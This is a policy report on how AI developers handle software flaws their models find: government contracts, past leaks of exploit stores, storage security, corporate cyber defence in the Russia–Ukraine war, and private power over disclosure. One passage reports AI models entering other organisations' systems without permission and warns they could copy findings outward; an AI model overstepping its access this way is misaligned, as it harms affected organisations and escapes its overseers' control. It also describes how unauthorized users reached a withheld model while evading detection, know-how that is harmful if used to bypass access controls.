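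Separation would work best for flaws that both teams can find. Suppose engineers at an agency find 100 flaws in widely used software, and the developer's public team, searching on its own, later finds 40 of them. Those 40 would go to vendors on the normal schedule, because the public team wouldn't know the agency wanted them kept quiet. The other 60 would stay secret. The overlap could be smaller if the agency had a better model or more computing time. The contract would also have to state that the agency has no claim on flaws the public team finds independently.

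The weak point is the top of the company, where a chief executive briefed by the agency could still tell the public team to wait. The team would need the right to take such an order to an outside auditor with a security clearance.

Another remedy is to apply the same deadline to findings made under contract. The deadline would have to run from when somebody confirms the flaw. Under Anthropic's current policy, it runs from when the developer reports the flaw. CISA should readily accept this term for flaws in shared software, since it wants them fixed. The NSA would probably refuse it for flaws it hopes to use. A developer could then decline that part of the work, or at least require the agency to put each flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process within a fixed time. The developer could not promise anything about flaws that the agency finds on its own, using a model the developer can't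 observe.

Developers could also publish, in broad ranges, how many flaws they found under government contracts, how many they reported to vendors, and how many had gone unreported for more than 90 days. Officials have accepted this kind of compromise before: companies already publish the number of national security letters they receive in ranges such as 0 to 499. If someone independent could check the figures, the ranges would show whether a developer held a handful of unreported flaws for its government customers or several thousand, without revealing which products had them.

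## What happens when a store of flaws is stolen or leaked?

An AI developer could follow its disclosure policy fully and still have its findings stolen. Since 2013 at least six organisations have lost control of flaws or exploits they were keeping private: two American intelligence agencies, two software makers and two firms that sold hacking tools to governments. The NSA's loss did the most damage, because other hackers used its tools in two attacks that probably cost billions of dollars.

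### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools and offered to sell more. The tools came from the Equation Group, which security researchers widely believe to be part of the NSA. Some of the tools attacked firewalls, and Cisco had to repair a flaw it hadn't known about.

The most harmful tool, EternalBlue, came out eight months later. It exploited a mistake in the way Windows shares files across a network and let an attacker take over a machine without its user clicking on anything. The NSA had known about the mistake for several years without telling Microsoft.

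| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first tools | 213 days before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the flaw behind EternalBlue | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

Microsoft credited nobody with finding the flaw. The *Washington Post* later reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. If so, the warning gave Windows users a month to install Microsoft's patch before the exploit became public, though the patch came seven months after the Shadow Brokers first appeared.

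Many users did not install the fix. Within two weeks of the leak in April, attackers had used the tools to infect more than 200,000 machines. WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them, then reached more than 300,000 computers in a few days and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A security researcher slowed it within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

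NotPetya started with a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world. Victims who paid the ransom could not get their files back. The United States and its allies blamed the Russian military.

Estimates of WannaCry's cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The usual figure for NotPetya is $10 billion, which comes from a White House assessment with no published calculation. Three of its victims, Merck, FedEx and Maersk, together reported losses of more than $1 billion, so a total in the billions is plausible. The leak's share of the blame is harder to estimate, because NotPetya also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so it could spread from an unpatched machine to patched ones on the same network.

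### Hacking Team and the CIA

Criminals moved much faster when no patch existed. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold surveillance software to police forces and spy agencies. On 5 July 2015 an intruder posted about 400 gigabytes of its files online, including a working exploit for Flash, then a common browser add-on for video and games. By 7 July criminals had added the exploit to exploit kits, ready-made packages that infect people who visit a hacked website. Adobe, which made Flash, released a patch on 8 July. Researchers found two more Flash flaws in the files, and criminals were using at least one of them before Adobe patched both on 14 July.

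Adobe could react in days because the files were leaked publicly and anyone could search them. If a thief had kept them private, Adobe would have had no reason to hurry.

The CIA learned that its files had been stolen only because they became public. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of documents about the agency's tools for hacking phones, computers and televisions. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had copied the files almost a year earlier. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes.

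An internal CIA review in 2017 found that the agency had not separated most of its sensitive hacking tools from one another. Staff shared administrator passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and users could open old material indefinitely. The reviewers admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the CIA might still not have known.

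WikiLeaks held back most of the working code, which probably limited the harm. But Cisco's engineers searched the documents and found a flaw in more than 300 models of the company's network switches. Cisco announced the flaw on 17 March and told customers to turn off the affected feature. It had no patch until May, after an outside researcher had published an exploit.

### Bug lists at Microsoft and Mozilla

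Software makers keep lists of unfixed flaws in their own products, and these lists closely resemble an AI developer's store. In *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013*, Menn (2017) interviewed five former Microsoft employees who said that a skilled hacking group had broken into the company's list. The list described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other products, and little more than a password protected it. Microsoft's public statement in February 2013 mentioned malicious software on a "small number of computers", but not the database.

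Microsoft tried to find out whether anyone had used the stolen information. It compared the dates when flaws were added to the database and patched with the dates of break-ins at other organisations. According to the five former employees, hackers had used some of the flaws on the list, but the company concluded that the hackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five thought the study had too little data to rule out a link. It relied on automatic crash reports, and sophisticated attacks often don't cause crashes.

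An AI developer would find it even harder to tell whether its list of flaws had been stolen. Other people with capable models may be finding the same flaws, so an attack that used one would not prove a theft. The developer could add decoy reports to the list, describing flaws in servers that it secretly monitored. Any attempt to exploit a decoy would reveal the theft, but a careful thief might never try one.

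The former employees believe Microsoft fixed the stolen flaws within months. Microsoft also separated the database from the company network and added a second login check.

Mozilla had a similar break-in and was much more open about it. In 2015 it announced that an attacker had seen private reports about Firefox, including ten severe flaws that were unpatched at the time, and had used one of them against Firefox users. Mozilla believed the attacker got in with a password that its owner had also used on another website. It urged people to update. Menn quotes Mozilla's chief legal officer, Denelle Dixon, as saying the company wanted to protect its users and help other companies learn.

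### The executive who sold exploits to Russia

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes how he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million and received $1.3 million. He continued after the FBI had interviewed him about the thefts.

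In a parallel release, the Department of Justice put his employer's loss at $35 million. The broker, Operation Zero, advertises to customers including the Russian government. When the US Treasury sanctioned it in February 2026, officials said it had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). Prosecutors claimed that the tools would have let Russia into "millions of digital devices", but the government has not published a count of victims.

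In *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Zetter reports that Williams's lawyer argued his client had access to all of Trenchant's products but sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm". Even if that is true, the company's other secrets were safe only because Williams chose not to sell them.

One set of leaked iPhone exploits may have come from Trenchant. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that passed through three groups in 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer was using it. That summer, suspected Russian spies placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant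 built at least part of the kit.

The suggestion that Williams sold the exploit kit to Russia is speculation. His thefts overlap with the period when the kit's newest exploits would have been most valuable, but Google could not determine how it spread.

Apple had already patched all 23 flaws by the time Google saw Coruna in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). It had fixed one of the most important in January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit. Coruna still worked on phones whose owners had not updated them, just as WannaCry worked on unpatched computers. A stolen list of flaws therefore remains useful for years after vendors have patched every flaw on it.

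### Outsiders, insiders and weak separation

| Holder | Who took the material | Known weakness | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | Outside hackers | Little more than a password | Former employees told a reporter in 2017 |
| Hacking Team, 2015 | An outside hacker | Poorly protected backups, by the hacker's account | The hacker posted the files |
| Mozilla, by 2015 | An outside hacker | A reused password | Mozilla announced it |
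| CIA, 2016 | An employee | Shared passwords and little separation | WikiLeaks published documents |
| NSA, by 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | The Shadow Brokers published tools |
| Trenchant, 2022–2025 | A senior manager | One person could reach every product | The US government prosecuted him |

Nobody outside the investigation knows how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools. Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked with the agency's hackers, took home about 50 terabytes of government data and was sentenced to nine years in prison. But investigators have not publicly shown that the tools came from him, and the group kept posting messages after his arrest.

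Stopping outsiders and stopping insiders require different defences. A second login check might have stopped the intruders at Microsoft and Mozilla, but not Schulte or Williams, who already had accounts. Dividing the store helps against both, because a stolen password or a dishonest employee then exposes only part of it. Few of these organisations seem to have done that, probably because engineers work faster when they can see everything. An AI developer is also tempted to keep all its findings in one place, because its staff need to search old ones for duplicates and a single list is easiest to search.

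### Where the copies of an AI developer's findings are

A finding starts in the container where the model searched, then goes into the developer's files along with the code that demonstrates it. Copies then go to other organisations. If Anthropic's six outside reviewers had divided their work equally, each would have seen about 1,060 findings by November 2026. Maintainers have copies in their inboxes and private bug trackers, and Project Glasswing's partners have their own lists. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, has the reports sent to it.

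A thief who broke into one maintainer's email would usually find flaws in only one project, but flaws in OpenSSL or Linux could be more useful to the thief than hundreds of reports about obscure programs. The AI developer's own files are the most valuable target because they also include findings that no maintainer has seen.

A developer can't protect its findings by securing its own network alone, because each copy held elsewhere adds some risk. Suppose ten organisations have the same report and each has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The 2% is only an assumption, and the calculation treats break-ins as independent, although one flaw in a popular email system could expose several of the organisations at once.

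Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published much about how they store unpatched findings, including who can open them, how long they are kept, and what security outside reviewers must have. Anthropic has published more about how it protects its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that a model needs to run. In May 2025 it announced stricter security, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, but did not claim this would stop the most capable state hackers.

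Those limits would do little to protect the findings, because text takes up much less space than model weights. If each report took up 50 kilobytes, the 6,009 findings the outside firms had confirmed would fit into about 300 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, more than 3,000 times as much. Anthropic has not published Mythos's size, but any frontier model is far harder to smuggle out than the reports.

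### Who got into Mythos

In the best-known security failure at an AI developer in 2026, a small group had been using Mythos Preview regularly without permission, Bloomberg reported in April. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, one member had legitimate access to other Anthropic models through a contractor that evaluated them. The group combined this access with details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works with AI developers, and guessed Mythos's online address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models.

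The group reportedly avoided security questions and gave the model simple tasks such as building websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes this to a wish to avoid detection, so the choice of tasks doesn't prove that the group had no interest in hacking. Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that a spokesperson also said the incident had not affected any of Anthropic's own systems.

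Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group took Mythos's weights or saw Anthropic's list of flaws. But they could have started a list of their own. They also got in without any advanced hacking, which is worrying for a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of how it could be misused.

Anthropic had another kind of failure when its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth such case in September. There is no public sign that any findings leaked this way, but a model that can reach the internet while searching for flaws could also copy its results to an outside machine.

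No frontier developer appears to have announced the theft of its findings or of its most capable models' weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because the CIA took almost a year to learn of its loss and Microsoft kept quiet about the stolen bug list for more than four years.

### A stolen list or a stolen model

A thief with the list could attack immediately, because the reports explain how to trigger each flaw and outside experts have already removed many false alarms. The developer would know which flaws were stolen and could warn every affected maintainer the same day, but volunteers would struggle to patch thousands of flaws at once.

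A thief who stole the model's weights instead of the store of flaws would still have to run the model to find flaws. Running a frontier model takes expensive computers, but a foreign intelligence agency could easily afford them. It could also remove the model's safeguards and search programs the developer had never examined. The developer would have no record of those searches, so it could not tell maintainers which flaws the thief had found. It could only run the same model on the most important software and hope to find the same flaws.

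The stolen list would slowly become less useful as owners installed patches, while the model could keep finding flaws in new software. The list would be more valuable to most criminals, because they could use it without much money or skill, but a state would probably prefer the model.

### Should developers delete what they have reported?

Once a maintainer has a report, the developer could delete its own copy. A thief would then find only the unreported flaws. The CIA's experience supports deleting old copies, since Schulte could copy years of old material that the agency had left accessible to its programmers.

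Deletion has drawbacks, however. Maintainers often ask questions, and a developer without the report could not answer them or check that a patch worked. It would also have trouble recognising duplicates. Anthropic has to keep the original text so that outsiders can check it against the public ledger. An auditor would need records too. Deleting everything would make it easy for a developer to hide that it had delayed a report for a government customer. Courts and investigators can also require a company to keep files.

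It would be better to treat the parts of a report differently. A working exploit is the most dangerous part, and the developer rarely needs it after the maintainer has reproduced the flaw. Anthropic could then delete its copy without breaking the ledger's check on the written report, because the report contains only a hash of the demonstration code. It could keep the report's full text encrypted on offline machines and require two people to open it. Staff could do their daily work from short records that list each project's name, the dates and the severity. Those records would still show a thief which projects to target, but not how to exploit the flaws.

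Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw after the patch and the waiting period, so keeping them secret no longer matters much after that. Unreported findings pose the greatest danger, because no maintainer can be working on a fix. Deleting them would mean losing the chance to fix those flaws. The developer can reduce the number of unreported findings by reporting faster, or by searching less until the people who check and patch the flaws have caught up.

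## What did private firms do as cyber defenders in the Russia–Ukraine war?

NotPetya, the 2017 attack that spread with the help of a stolen NSA tool, began in Ukraine. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that the Russian military hackers behind NotPetya launched a new destructive program against 19 Ukrainian government bodies and infrastructure operators on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion. This time, American and European companies joined the defence and had to decide whom to warn, whom to protect and which requests to refuse. An AI developer that knows of many unpatched software flaws could face similar decisions in another war.

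### Warnings, data moves and satellite internet

Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* describes how the company detected a cyberattack on Ukraine several hours before the first missiles and told the Ukrainian government immediately. The attack used a wiper, a program that destroys the data on a computer so that the machine can't start, which Microsoft named FoxBlade. Within three hours the company had updated Defender, its antivirus software, to recognise the wiper. It also shared information with NATO and American officials. The *New York Times* reported that Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, asked Microsoft to pass details to Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries in case the attack spread.

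Microsoft and ESET, a Slovak security company, both spotted the wiper. ESET announced it on 23 February after seeing it on hundreds of Ukrainian machines.

Microsoft later mapped Ukrainian devices that lacked patches for known flaws and gave the results to the government. Such a list would have been just as useful to Russian hackers. Microsoft also remotely switched on a Defender feature that limits which programs can change protected files. Administrators would normally do this themselves, but travelling between offices could be dangerous in wartime, so Ukraine used special legal measures to authorise Microsoft to do it.

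Other companies helped move data out of the country. Ukrainian law had required government data to stay on local servers, which missiles could destroy, until parliament changed the law on 17 February. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future* describes a meeting with officials on the day of the invasion. By that weekend, Amazon had delivered rugged storage devices to Ukraine to copy data and move it to data centres abroad. In less than four months, it moved more than 10 million gigabytes, including data from 42 government authorities. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, replaced 3,500 local servers in under 45 days.

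Google expanded a free service that absorbs floods of junk traffic meant to knock websites offline. More than 150 Ukrainian websites were using it by March 2022, according to ITPro's *Google uncovers Russian phishing campaign targeting Ukrainian news provider*. *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense* (Beecroft, 2022) reports that Cloudflare moved encryption keys and set up its servers in Ukraine to stop working if anyone disconnected them. In April, ESET helped Ukraine's emergency response team analyse Industroyer2, a program built to cut off electricity, and the defenders stopped it in time.

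Russia's best-known cyberattack of the war disabled modems on Viasat's satellite network about an hour before troops crossed the border. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX. Musk activated the service in Ukraine within hours, and the first terminals arrived on 28 February.

### Who paid

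The companies gave much of this help free, but governments paid for a good deal of the rest.

| Payer | What it paid for | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud services, security and other aid | More than $700 million since 2022 |
| Amazon | Cloud services, relief supplies and other aid | More than $75 million by December 2022 |
| SpaceX | Starlink terminals and service | About $80 million by October 2022, according to Musk |
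| United States | Cyber assistance | More than $82 million over about two years |
| Britain | Security firms working for Ukrainian agencies | £6.35 million at first |
| Poland | Starlink subscriptions | About $50 million a year, according to its foreign minister |

Microsoft gave its figure when it announced that it would continue free support through 2027. That total had been $239 million in June 2022. The American figure comes from The Record's *Western cyber aid to Ukraine faces strain as Russia's war drags on*.

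These amounts aren't comparable. Amazon includes blankets and medical supplies in its total, and a cloud company can value a free service at far more than it costs to provide. The companies could also gain customers. PrivatBank's head of IT, for example, planned to stay in the cloud after the war.

Starlink's service in Ukraine relied on public money from early on. In April 2022 the US aid agency USAID announced a delivery of 5,000 terminals. It had bought 1,333 of them, and SpaceX had donated the rest. In September SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying, CNN reported. By SpaceX's own figures, governments and other donors had paid at least part of the cost of about 85% of the 20,000 terminals then in Ukraine, and about 30% of the cost of the internet service. Musk backed down after CNN's report, but in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for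 Ukraine.

### How much did the companies' help matter?

Microsoft counted eight destructive programs used against 48 Ukrainian organisations in the first four months of the war and concluded that the defence had been stronger than the attack. It credited the move to the cloud, better threat detection and its ability to send protective updates quickly over the internet.

Microsoft sells all of these things. A dozen experts criticised its evidence in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts question Microsoft’s Ukraine report*. They mainly criticised its claim that Russia had combined cyber and conventional weapons in an assault on a nuclear power plant. Microsoft had seen hackers moving through the power company's network the day before troops attacked the plant, but that doesn't show the hackers helped the troops. The Modern War Institute at West Point added that hacking a target and then shelling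 it could indicate poor coordination, since the shelling might ruin the hackers' work. Microsoft stood by its report.

Microsoft reported that only 29% of Russian intrusions had succeeded in a spying campaign against organisations in 42 countries other than Ukraine. CyberScoop describes an expert questioning the figure as a finding about intrusions against Ukraine, so the criticism seems misplaced.

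The most careful independent assessment is more favourable to the companies than their critics' complaints might suggest. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, examined 25 possible reasons why Russian hacking had so little military effect and rated six of them highly important. Three were forms of help from foreign companies: cloud migration, security services and Starlink. The other three were that Russia had too few hackers for a war of that size, that it was slow to replace the tools it had used, and that Ukraine's internet had many providers and no obvious choke points.

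Bateman doubted that any single factor was decisive and thought Russia would probably have done little better even if several had been different. The timing supports his view, since Russia's destructive attacks fell sharply within weeks of the invasion, while Ukraine was still moving data to the cloud in late July. Ukraine had also prepared for years with foreign help. Between 2015 and 2017 it had suffered two power cuts caused by hackers and the NotPetya attack, but nothing as serious happened from 2018 until the invasion.

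The companies' help did not stop every major attack. In December 2023, hackers cut off phone and internet service for about 24 million customers of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Aspen Digital's *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* (2025) counts 1,739 cyber incidents in the first half of 2024, up 19% on the previous six months, but judges Ukraine's defence highly resilient.

Starlink probably made the clearest difference on the battlefield. In May 2022 fewer than 1% of Ukrainians used it on a given day, but they included front-line soldiers who depended on it for orders and for flying drones. That dependence gave SpaceX much more influence over the fighting than a company that protected websites had.

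### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off Starlink near the coast, so the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk later added that American sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without the government's permission.

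A Reuters investigation in July 2025 made a more serious allegation about the same month. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* relays the account of three people familiar with the order, who said Musk had coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive because he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Troops lost communications and failed to surround a Russian position. Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but didn't specify what was wrong. Ukraine still recaptured the city of Kherson that November.

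Musk's decision about Crimea is easier to defend than his reported decision about Kherson, because a company can reasonably decline to extend its service for a naval attack, especially where sanctions apply. If the Kherson account is true, he withdrew a service from soldiers who were relying on it in battle, apparently without warning them. In both cases a private individual made a military decision based on his own guess about how Russia would react, and the public had no record to check the competing accounts against.

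SpaceX continued to limit how Ukraine used Starlink. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to stop Ukraine from using the service to control drones. The *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon's purchase a few months later let the government, rather than SpaceX, decide where several hundred new terminals would work.

Russian forces also obtained Starlink terminals. In early February 2026, after Ukraine found terminals on Russian attack drones, SpaceX restricted those that were moving fast, and Ukraine began registering terminals it approved. Ukrainian officials said unregistered terminals, including those used by Russian troops, then stopped working.

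### When Washington cut off satellite images

The American government can also decide whether a private supplier's help continues. Ukraine got commercial satellite images from Maxar, an American company, through a programme run by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In early March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelenskyy argued in the Oval Office, the administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. On 7 March Maxar confirmed that the government had also suspended Ukrainian users' accounts in the programme. The administration resumed its support on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed to a proposed 30-day ceasefire.

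The government, not Maxar, suspended access to the images. It had paid for them and controlled who could see them through its programme. The suspension showed that officials could cut off an important supply to Ukraine within days, though not that they could stop every private sale.

Ukraine had reason to worry about Starlink as well. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's access while pressing Kyiv for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report.

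### Could Russia lawfully attack the companies?

Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, armies may not deliberately attack civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Employees of Microsoft or SpaceX are civilians. Guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation:

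1. The act is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things the law protects.
2. The act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of an operation that does.
3. The act is designed to help one side at the other's expense.

An engineer who protects a ministry's payroll from wiper malware would normally not meet these conditions, but one who gave Ukrainian gunners the live position of a Russian unit probably would.

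The law treats equipment differently from people. An army may attack an object if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A Starlink terminal that carries orders to troops can meet that test even though a private company made it. A data centre that runs an army's systems might too, but the attacker would have to take precautions and could not cause excessive harm to civilians. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites could be legitimate targets. Some could be, but an owner's sympathy for Ukraine is not enough to make a satellite a target.

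Under these rules, an AI developer should be safe reporting a flaw to a software vendor, even if the patch also protects an army's computers. Writing an exploit for a particular military attack is much closer to direct participation. In practice, geography probably protects developers more than the rules do, because a missile strike on a company in California would be an attack on the United States.

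### Why Ukraine received so much help

No similar group of companies seems to have formed to defend Sudan or Ethiopia, which also had devastating wars in these years. People involved in the Ukrainian effort told Beecroft that it was an exceptional response to unusual circumstances. Ukraine had a capable government that asked for help, existing relationships with the companies, and strong support from the countries where they were based. He found that the companies acted for business and reputational reasons as well as from a sincere wish to protect civilians.

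The companies also had less to lose in Russia than they might elsewhere. Microsoft stopped new sales there in March 2022. Bateman questions whether Western technology companies would be as willing to help Taiwan against China, where the commercial stakes could be quite different.

In other wars, a government may be an obstacle to such help. During the war in Tigray, Ethiopia's government cut off the region's communications. When Musk offered Starlink to aid organisations in Gaza in 2023, Israel objected, and a hospital there got the service only in July 2024. A developer that says it will help war victims would therefore need to decide what to do when a government opposes that help.

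### Whom should an AI developer warn?

Microsoft could see an attack on Ukrainian computers, so it knew who needed a warning. SpaceX could block one terminal and leave another working. By contrast, an AI developer that finds a software flaw often can't tell who is about to exploit it, and both armies may run the flawed software.

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a firewall that protects a Ukrainian power company, a Russian hospital and a Russian army depot. If the model's developer tells the manufacturer, all three can eventually install a patch. If it tells only Ukraine, the power company may be able to protect itself sooner, but Ukrainian hackers could use the flaw against the depot, and the hospital would stay exposed. If it tells nobody, Russian hackers may find the flaw and attack the power company.

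The developer should tell the manufacturer first, on the same schedule as in peacetime, because secrecy would endanger civilians in both countries and everyone else who owns the firewall. The patch would also help the depot, and critics could object that this treats the invader and the invaded country alike. But the developer can still take Ukraine's side without leaving anyone else's software unrepaired. It can scan the Ukrainian government's code with permission, or help Ukraine's hospitals and power companies install patches, which is close to what Microsoft did.

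An earlier warning makes sense if hackers are already using the flaw and the manufacturer can't produce a patch in time. The developer could tell the power company to turn off the vulnerable feature without explaining how to exploit it. Publishing the same advice would also protect the Russian hospital, unless it revealed the flaw to more attackers.

It is harder to decide what to do about a flaw found only in Russian military software. Reporting it would help the invading army and might violate sanctions, while giving it to Ukraine would make the AI developer a weapons supplier. Staying silent is easier to defend here than with the firewall, provided the developer has good evidence that no civilian system contains the same code. The published disclosure policies don't address this case, and a developer should decide before a war, when no army is waiting for an answer, how to handle it.

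A developer that plans to warn an ally directly also has to expect that its own government might tell it to stop, much as officials cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images. If the developer had already reported the flaw to the software's manufacturer, the manufacturer could still repair it.

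## What power could this knowledge give a private firm, and what would check it?

A company that decides who hears about a software flaw, and when, has power over everyone who runs the software. There is no public sign that an AI developer has used its findings to pressure, cheat or spy on anyone. But other companies have done several of the things a developer might try.

In the table, "demonstrated" means somebody has done it. "Plausible" means a developer could do it now, though nobody has reported a case. "Speculative" means it would take much more capable AI than exists today.

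| Use of the knowledge | Nearest real case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing bad news about a rival | Google publishing a Windows flaw two days before the patch | Plausible |
| Protecting some companies first | Project Glasswing; the Zero Day Initiative's filters | Demonstrated, but not as an abuse |
| Bargaining with a government | Anthropic's reported NSA contract | Demonstrated for access to a model, plausible for a list of flaws |
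| Betting against a company's shares | MedSec and Muddy Waters | Demonstrated by a security firm |
| Secretly breaking into other systems | Ticketmaster and a competitor | Demonstrated with stolen passwords, plausible with a developer's flaws |
| Helping a small group seize power | None | Speculative |

### Timing bad news about a rival

Anthropic and OpenAI have no fixed time limit for reporting a flaw, so either could hold back one in a competitor's product until reporting it would be useful. For example, if the competitor planned a big product launch for 1 December, the developer could report a serious flaw in its browser on 2 September, so that the 90-day deadline expired on launch day.

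The competitor could spoil the plan by patching quickly, or retaliate by searching the developer's apps for flaws. When Microsoft accused Google of a "gotcha" in 2015, Google could point to its public tracker and to a deadline that was the same for everyone. Anthropic would have less to point to. In October 2026 it described attacks on products made by Google and Microsoft, both of which compete with it in AI. It waited 45 days after the patches, as it promises in its policy, and nothing suggests that it chose the date to hurt anyone. But outsiders can't see how long it had known about each flaw before reporting it.

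### Choosing who gets protection first

The security company Trend Micro owns the Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws and reports them to vendors. Trend Micro's paying customers get filters that block attacks on those flaws before the vendor releases a patch. The filters don't reveal the flaws, and the vendor already knows about them, but everyone else has to wait for the patch.

Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos Preview, which it first gave to twelve partner organisations and about forty other groups, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*. JPMorganChase is the only bank among the partners named in CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*, though the forty other groups may have included banks. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, says in Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired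 spending wave* that every chief executive now wants to know how to get access.

It made sense to give early access first to organisations whose software many others depend on. But a developer might give early access in return for something unrelated, such as a bigger contract or support for a bill. American competition law might not prevent this, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist generally need not help its competitors. The advantage from each flaw ends once everyone has installed the vendor's patch.

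Demanding money to keep quiet about a flaw would be much riskier. In 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 and disguised it as a reward for reporting a bug, but the hackers later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit extortion. They had stolen data, so the case doesn't settle what would happen to a developer that had only found a flaw, but any company that demanded payment for its silence would still risk prosecution.

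### Bargaining with a government

AI Central reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, four other AI companies and two security firms in the week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A developer with such a model can clearly get the attention of senior officials, though nobody reported a bargain. The White House later reportedly accepted an NSA contract without the "any lawful use" clause, while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

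Anthropic's bargaining power in that case came from the model, but a developer could also gain some from a list of flaws. It might offer the NSA early notice of flaws in Chinese routers and ask for looser export rules in return. A threat to withhold information about flaws in hospital software would probably fail, because the American government has its own hackers, can turn to other developers, and has shown that it can blacklist a company or restrict its models.

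A small country may have to accept whatever terms a developer offers if it has no experts who can find software flaws and no influence over the developer's home government. Ukraine depended on SpaceX for Starlink in much the same way.

### The bet against St. Jude Medical

After 18 months of research without any revenue, MedSec, a small security company, concluded that St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators had serious security flaws. It approached Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, instead of telling St. Jude.

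Muddy Waters sold St. Jude's shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. If the price has fallen, the short-seller keeps the difference, minus fees. MedSec acknowledged that it would share in the gains, according to Carrier Management (2016). MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said the money would help pay for technology to secure medical devices, according to a report carried by Lincoln Daily News.

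Muddy Waters published the claims on 25 August 2016. *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019) puts the immediate fall in St. Jude's shares at about 8%, while Lincoln Daily News gives 10% during the day and 5% at the close. The size of the real bet was unclear, but a $10 million bet against the shares would earn $500,000 before fees from a 5% fall.

St. Jude sued both firms in September, seeking damages and any profits they had made. It accused them of frightening patients and cited three University of Michigan researchers who it said had refuted the report, according to Cardiovascular Business. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later confirmed that a hacker could remotely drain a device's battery or make it deliver inappropriate shocks, though nobody had documented an attack on a patient. In April 2017 the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which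 had bought St. Jude in January and taken over the lawsuit.

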